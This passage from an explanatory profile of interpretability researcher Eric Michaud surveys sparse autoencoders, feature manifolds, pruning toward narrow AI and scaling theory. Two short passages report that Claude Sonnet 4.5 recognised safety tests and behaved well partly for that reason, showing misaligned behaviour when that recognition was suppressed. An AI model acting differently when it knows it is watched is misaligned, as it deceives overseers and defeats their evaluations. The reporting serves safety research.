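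The interventions are strong evidence that these two models calculate with circles, at least on these problems. It is less clear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and did not know whether such features were rare or their method was missing them. Anthropic's researchers later found a more complicated example, a curve that represents the length of a line of text. Researchers call such curves and surfaces feature manifolds.

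### Python programs, cheaper autoencoders and maps of features

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the Tegmark group's most ambitious aim, to turn what a network has learned into a program that people can verify, and did so without autoencoders. It used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal state after each. Michaud was one of four equal first authors.

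Their program searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a master's thesis by Liao (2024), also covers this simplifying step. The program then looks for bits or whole numbers encoded in the network's internal states. For instance, if the states form four tight clusters, they may stand for two bits. Finally, it searches for formulas that connect these values and writes the formulas as Python code.

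The method worked on 32 of 62 small tasks. From a network trained to add binary numbers, it recovered the schoolbook method of carrying a digit, and the researchers formally proved that the resulting code adds any two binary numbers correctly. GPT-4 Turbo, given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 tasks, but the method solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. That comparison dates from January 2024 and does not cover current models. The method failed when a network's internal states were too noisy, or when the network stored information as continuous quantities instead of whole numbers. Language models are also far larger than these networks, and the team did not claim that the method would work on them yet.

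Mudide led a project to reduce the computation that autoencoders need. Anthropic had trained one with 34 million features on a commercial model and estimated that far more remained to be found. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) split one large autoencoder into several small ones and trained a router to send each piece of activity to just one of them. On GPT-2, this often reached the same reconstruction error with about a tenth of the computation. But several of the small autoencoders may need the same feature, and about 5 to 10% of the features were near-copies of others. This duplication made the split autoencoder less accurate than an ordinary one with the same total number of features.

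In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues studied how features are arranged, using autoencoders that Google had released for its Gemma 2 2B model. Engels and Tegmark had the idea. Michaud shared first authorship with Yuxiao Li and David Baek, and the paper credits him with software, analysis, figures and part of the writing.

Their clearest result was that features active in the same stretches of text tend to point in similar directions. Features for mathematics and computer code, for example, formed their own region, which the researchers compared to a lobe of the brain. They also looked for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen, in which the step from the first word to the second matches the step from the third to the fourth. They found mostly noise among the autoencoder's features. Parallelograms appeared in the model's own activity after they removed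 irrelevant directions such as word length, but some improvement was to be expected because they chose which directions to keep by how well these separated known relations. They did not explain why features have this geometry.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

The following year, Engels reported evidence that autoencoders may not find a model's true features. Engels's thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025), compared simple classifiers trained on autoencoder features with ones trained on the model's original activity. If the features were the concepts the model uses, they should have helped the classifiers learn from fewer examples or generalise better, but they did not. Autoencoders of different sizes also tended to reconstruct the same tokens badly, which suggests that larger ones would not solve the problem.

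Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reached a similar view. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. Engels co-wrote the piece, according to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and thought it had measured progress badly. Researchers had ranked autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activity with a given number of active features, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error meant in practice. The split autoencoder that Michaud worked on with Mudide was judged a success by the same measure.

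The team now starts from a concrete safety problem and uses whichever method works. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders had done poorly when DeepMind tried them on practical tasks. The team had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. This result doesn't contradict the experiment with professors and nurses, in which the improvement came from a person choosing which features to delete.

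Some researchers think this gives up too early. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points to steady progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a tool that puts a model's thoughts into words may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor.

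Researchers who still want a full explanation disagree about what its parts should be. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that autoencoders break manifolds into many small, partly redundant features, and proposed treating groups of features as the unit. Engels, Michaud and their coauthors had relied on this fragmentation when they found circles by grouping features. In a later paper, Michaud studied how manifolds affect the way autoencoders scale.

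Others propose going back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. On the subject–verb test from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough. The earlier figure of 1,500 may be higher partly because Marks and colleagues counted every number in the model's activity vectors as a neuron, whereas Arora and colleagues counted only those in the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

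In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that treated positive and negative activity separately, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts may have started with one concept and expanded to neighbouring ones. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on how much weak activity is counted and what qualifies as one job.

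*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a theoretical paper from earlier in the year, supports the older view. It proved that if few features are active at once, one layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, in a form that later layers can easily read. This shows that superposition is possible, but not that trained models rely on it. Returning to neurons also would not remove the difficulty with circles, since a circle can be spread across many neurons just as it can across many autoencoder features.

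## How did his doctorate end, and what has he done and argued since?

If a network spreads each concept across many neurons, its skills may be hard to separate. Michaud ran into this problem in his last year at MIT, when he tried to make networks that kept some skills and lost the rest.

### Can a model have only the skills one wants?

The best AI system for a particular job is usually a general one, so a coding assistant also contains information about Roman history and recipes, which takes up space and doesn't help with code. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark looked for ways to build systems that are strong in only one area. These would be cheaper to run and perhaps safer. A narrow system might lack dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, and might be easier to understand or verify. Acting independently in the world also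 takes a wide range of skills, so people may be less likely to lose control of a collection of narrow tools.

The three researchers studied when the obvious method, training a network only on the desired task, fails. They extended the parity tasks from the quantization paper, in which every skill was independent of the others. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to compute the parity of four positions in a string of 64 bits, meaning whether the number of ones was odd or even. In a fifth, composite task, it had to compute the parity of all 16 positions together. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically within the first 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within two billion.

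Parity is hard to learn because a network that tracks only 15 of the 16 positions does no better than chance, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64. There are only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Once a network has the four simple answers, it can combine them to get the composite answer.

Networks with two hidden layers can compute the simple answers in the first layer and combine them in the second. They learned the composite task much faster than networks with one hidden layer, and somewhat more often (27 of 40 against 19). But the simple tasks also helped networks with one hidden layer, so combining answers across layers cannot be the whole explanation.

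Michaud and colleagues called the task "fairly contrived" and did not know how often real skills depend on each other this strongly. They pointed out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. But the experiment exposes a gap in the quantization model, in which networks learn skills in order of usefulness. Even when every training example involved a skill, a network could fail to learn it because it lacked the simpler ones.

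If some narrow skills require broad training, the alternative is to train a general network and cut it down. The simplest way is pruning, or deleting neurons. The team trained small networks on two families of parity tasks, then tried to keep one family's composite task while removing the other's. They measured how much deleting each neuron changed the loss on the wanted task, then pruned the neurons with the smallest effect first.

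Accuracy on the wanted task fell quickly, but another 1,000 steps of training on that task often restored it. That is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived. Part of the unwanted skill often survived too. How far the two skills overlapped depended heavily on the random starting weights, and pruning did separate them in some networks.

A different kind of extra training worked better. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network to minimise

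(loss on the wanted task) + λ × (‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖ + ‖w₃‖ + …)

where ‖w₁‖ is the norm of the first neuron's parameters, and so on, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay pulls less and less on a parameter as it shrinks. This penalty pulls on a neuron with the same force however small its parameters are, so a neuron that contributes little to the wanted task shrinks all the way to zero. Afterwards, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning.

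They then compared pruning with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the output probabilities of a large one. The first test was recognising handwritten even digits with at least 97% accuracy. They pruned a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons that could recognise all ten digits. For a given final size, pruning needed fewer training examples than either alternative. It also produced networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons that met the accuracy target, which the other methods could not do consistently.

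The second test was predicting Python code with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Deleting neurons from its MLP layers raised the loss sharply, but a little more training on Python brought it back down, even with 80% of those neurons gone. For a given size and amount of Python text, the pruned models did substantially better than models trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama. The researchers called this finding tentative because they had not tuned the training settings for each model. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train Llama originally, so it applies only to someone who already has a general model.

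After a moderate amount of further training, deleting parts of Llama at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. The method had evidently not found a separate set of Python neurons. Most of pruning's advantage may therefore come from starting with trained weights, whichever ones remain. The team didn't test what else the pruned Llama and digit networks could still do, so these two tests show that pruning is an efficient way to make a small model, but not that it removes dangerous knowledge.

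### The thesis

Michaud called his thesis *Decomposing Deep Neural Network Minds into Parts*. He says his doctoral work aimed to understand the mechanisms inside networks, and how and why networks learn them. The title reflects the claim that a network's computation divides into many parts, only a few of which it uses on any one input. The quanta were his first version of those parts, and feature circuits gave a more detailed picture of how they might work.

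According to the paper on narrow AI, this claim affects how easily narrow systems can be built. If a general model is a large collection of circuits for particular tasks, engineers could in principle copy only the circuits they want into a smaller model. If its abilities come from a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be much harder to build. The experiments don't show which is true, because a skill can be a distinct part of the computation even if it shares all its neurons with other skills.

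In March 2025, near the end of his doctorate, Michaud discussed his next step on a podcast with his friend Anthony Campolo. According to the summary of ajcwebdev's *AI in Academia with Eric Michaud*, companies had far more computing power, while universities allowed more freedom for inventive theory. Michaud went to work at a company that summer.

### Goodfire and the missing features

Michaud became a resident at Goodfire in San Francisco, where he worked with Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath on a possible flaw in sparse autoencoders. Researchers had built autoencoders with millions of features, hoping that each increase in size would uncover rarer concepts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked whether a larger autoencoder might instead use its extra capacity to describe common concepts in ever finer detail.

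They used the word "latents" for the autoencoder's own units and kept "features" for what the model being studied represents. If every feature is either on or off, one latent is enough for each. An autoencoder with N latents then does best by learning the N most common features. If the frequencies of the features follow a power law, its loss also falls as a power law as N grows, as in the quantization model, where quanta play the role of features.

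A feature manifold, such as the circle for the days of the week, can take up more latents. When the three trained autoencoders on points around a circle, four latents described it roughly. With 24, each latent covered a short arc, and the loss was slightly lower. Adding latents kept lowering the loss until there were dozens on the circle.

To work out what this does to a large autoencoder, they adapted a theory of neural scaling that Ari Brill had published in 2024. Rank the features from most to least common. Suppose that feature number i occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving a feature n latents reduces its loss in proportion to n^−β. A large β means that a few latents are enough, and a small β means that the loss keeps falling slowly as latents are added. Training should divide the latents so that one more would reduce the total loss equally wherever it went. Feature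 i then receives a number of latents proportional to

i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

If β is larger than α, γ is less than 1, so the shares of the rare features add up to a large part of the total, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, γ is greater than 1, and the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the autoencoder is. The number of features found then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features.

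A single manifold can be enough to take up most of an autoencoder's latents. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold, and all the others were either on or off. When β was far below α, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold.

Whether real autoencoders behave like this depends on two unknown numbers, α and β. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents were active in Google's autoencoders for Gemma 2. If features correspond to quanta, published scaling laws for language models would imply an α between 0.07 and 0.34. They measured a β of about 0.05 for points on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, which is below all these estimates of α. On these numbers alone, autoencoders would be in the bad regime.

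But points on the surface of a sphere all lie at the same distance from its centre, whereas a real feature can vary in strength as well as direction. When the researchers let the distance vary, the loss stopped improving once the autoencoder had about two latents for each dimension. It had apparently learned one latent for each direction along each axis of the space. Engels, Michaud and their coauthors had seen such variation in distance in real language models. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath considered this probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause the problem in practice.

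They also looked directly for latents crowding onto one small manifold, which should point in almost the same direction. In the Gemma autoencoders, few latents had such a close neighbour. In the one case they examined in detail, the neighbours never activated in more than 250 million tokens, so they could not have been representing a manifold. Autoencoders trained on an image-recognition network had more near-identical latents, but these may have been duplicates.

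The paper leaves the question open. Its theory also assumes that each latent is used for only one feature and that different features lie at right angles, neither of which holds exactly in real models. The 2026 study of concept manifolds found autoencoders breaking manifolds into many small pieces. This somewhat supports the original worry, although using a few dozen latents on a common manifold is a much smaller problem than using millions.

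### From Goodfire to the Astera Institute

Michaud's CV from January 2026 lists no job after Goodfire, but it includes two talks from November 2025, one at the Enigma Project at Stanford and one for Simplex and the Astera Institute in Emeryville. His latest documented affiliation is Astera, on the April 2026 theory paper, which gives no job title or team. Simplex, which develops a mathematical theory of how networks organise information, is the largest effort described in Astera's *AI Safety*, but that page does not mention Michaud, so placing him there would be a guess. His profile on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, is out of date and still describes him as a doctoral student at MIT.

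He wrote the theory paper with 13 others, mostly at universities. Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is starting to emerge, and that it will resemble mechanics in physics. A network in training moves through the space of its possible parameters under gradients, much as a physical object moves through space under forces. The proposed "learning mechanics" would predict overall quantities such as the loss without most of the detail, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

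The paper describes five kinds of progress. Researchers have found simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly, and limits, such as infinitely wide layers, in which the mathematics becomes easier. They have also found simple laws, including neural scaling laws, that hold across many experiments. They have learned to separate the effects of some training settings, so that settings chosen on a small model can carry over to a large one. Finally, they have found that very different networks often learn similar representations.

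Simon and colleagues see mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics as its physics. Michaud has worked on both. They want quantitative predictions that experiments can prove wrong, which is a demanding standard for Michaud's own theory. His quantization model makes such predictions about scaling exponents, but the quanta hypothesis behind it still lacks a clean test. Their paper lists predicting scaling laws among ten open directions for research.

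The paper also argues that a theory would help with safety, because governments will probably need to regulate powerful AI systems and it is hard to regulate something nobody can describe clearly. The hope, not yet realized, is that a theory would identify the quantities that matter for oversight and give interpretability a firmer foundation.

### What he thinks interpretability can do for safety

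According to ajcwebdev's summary of the March 2025 podcast, Michaud thought that studying a model's circuits might reveal unintended behaviour before users encountered it, but that progress in interpretability was slow and would need sustained work in several fields.

His 2026 essays are more specific about what could go wrong. If a model's computation divides into sparsely used parts whose frequencies follow a power law, it will have a very long tail of rare parts. With α at 0.5, the millionth part would be used a billionth as often as the first. Researchers find mechanisms by running a model on a sample of text, so they could easily miss one that is almost never active in the sample. A larger autoencoder would not necessarily help, even without the problem he studied at Goodfire.

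Michaud hopes that the mechanisms that matter for safety are common enough to find. In one encouraging case, researchers found and suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested. But a model that recognises many of its tests will use such a representation often. A mechanism that causes harm only in a very unusual situation would be much harder to find and could still be dangerous.

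He also acknowledges a more basic uncertainty, since no one has shown that a network has a single "right" decomposition. Either autoencoder features or neurons may be closer to how the model works, or both may just be convenient ways to divide up something that has no natural parts. For safety, a convenient description may be enough if it lets people predict and change what a model does, but it would be weaker evidence that they had found every mechanism that matters.

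Michaud suggests that interpretability and cognitive science may turn out to be studying the same thing. Cognitive scientists also try to explain intelligent behaviour by dividing a mind into parts, though they cannot record everything that happens inside a brain or rerun its development with one change. Simon and colleagues hope that the principles of learning in artificial networks will help to explain biological intelligence.

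He has also co-written two large surveys of problems in AI safety. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), led by Stephen Casper, covers the common method of training a language model with a reward learned from people's judgements, which is close to what Michaud had studied at CHAI. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) covers his own field, and his co-authors included Tegmark, McGrath and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The surveys have 32 and 29 authors respectively, so neither is good evidence of Michaud's own opinion on any particular point.
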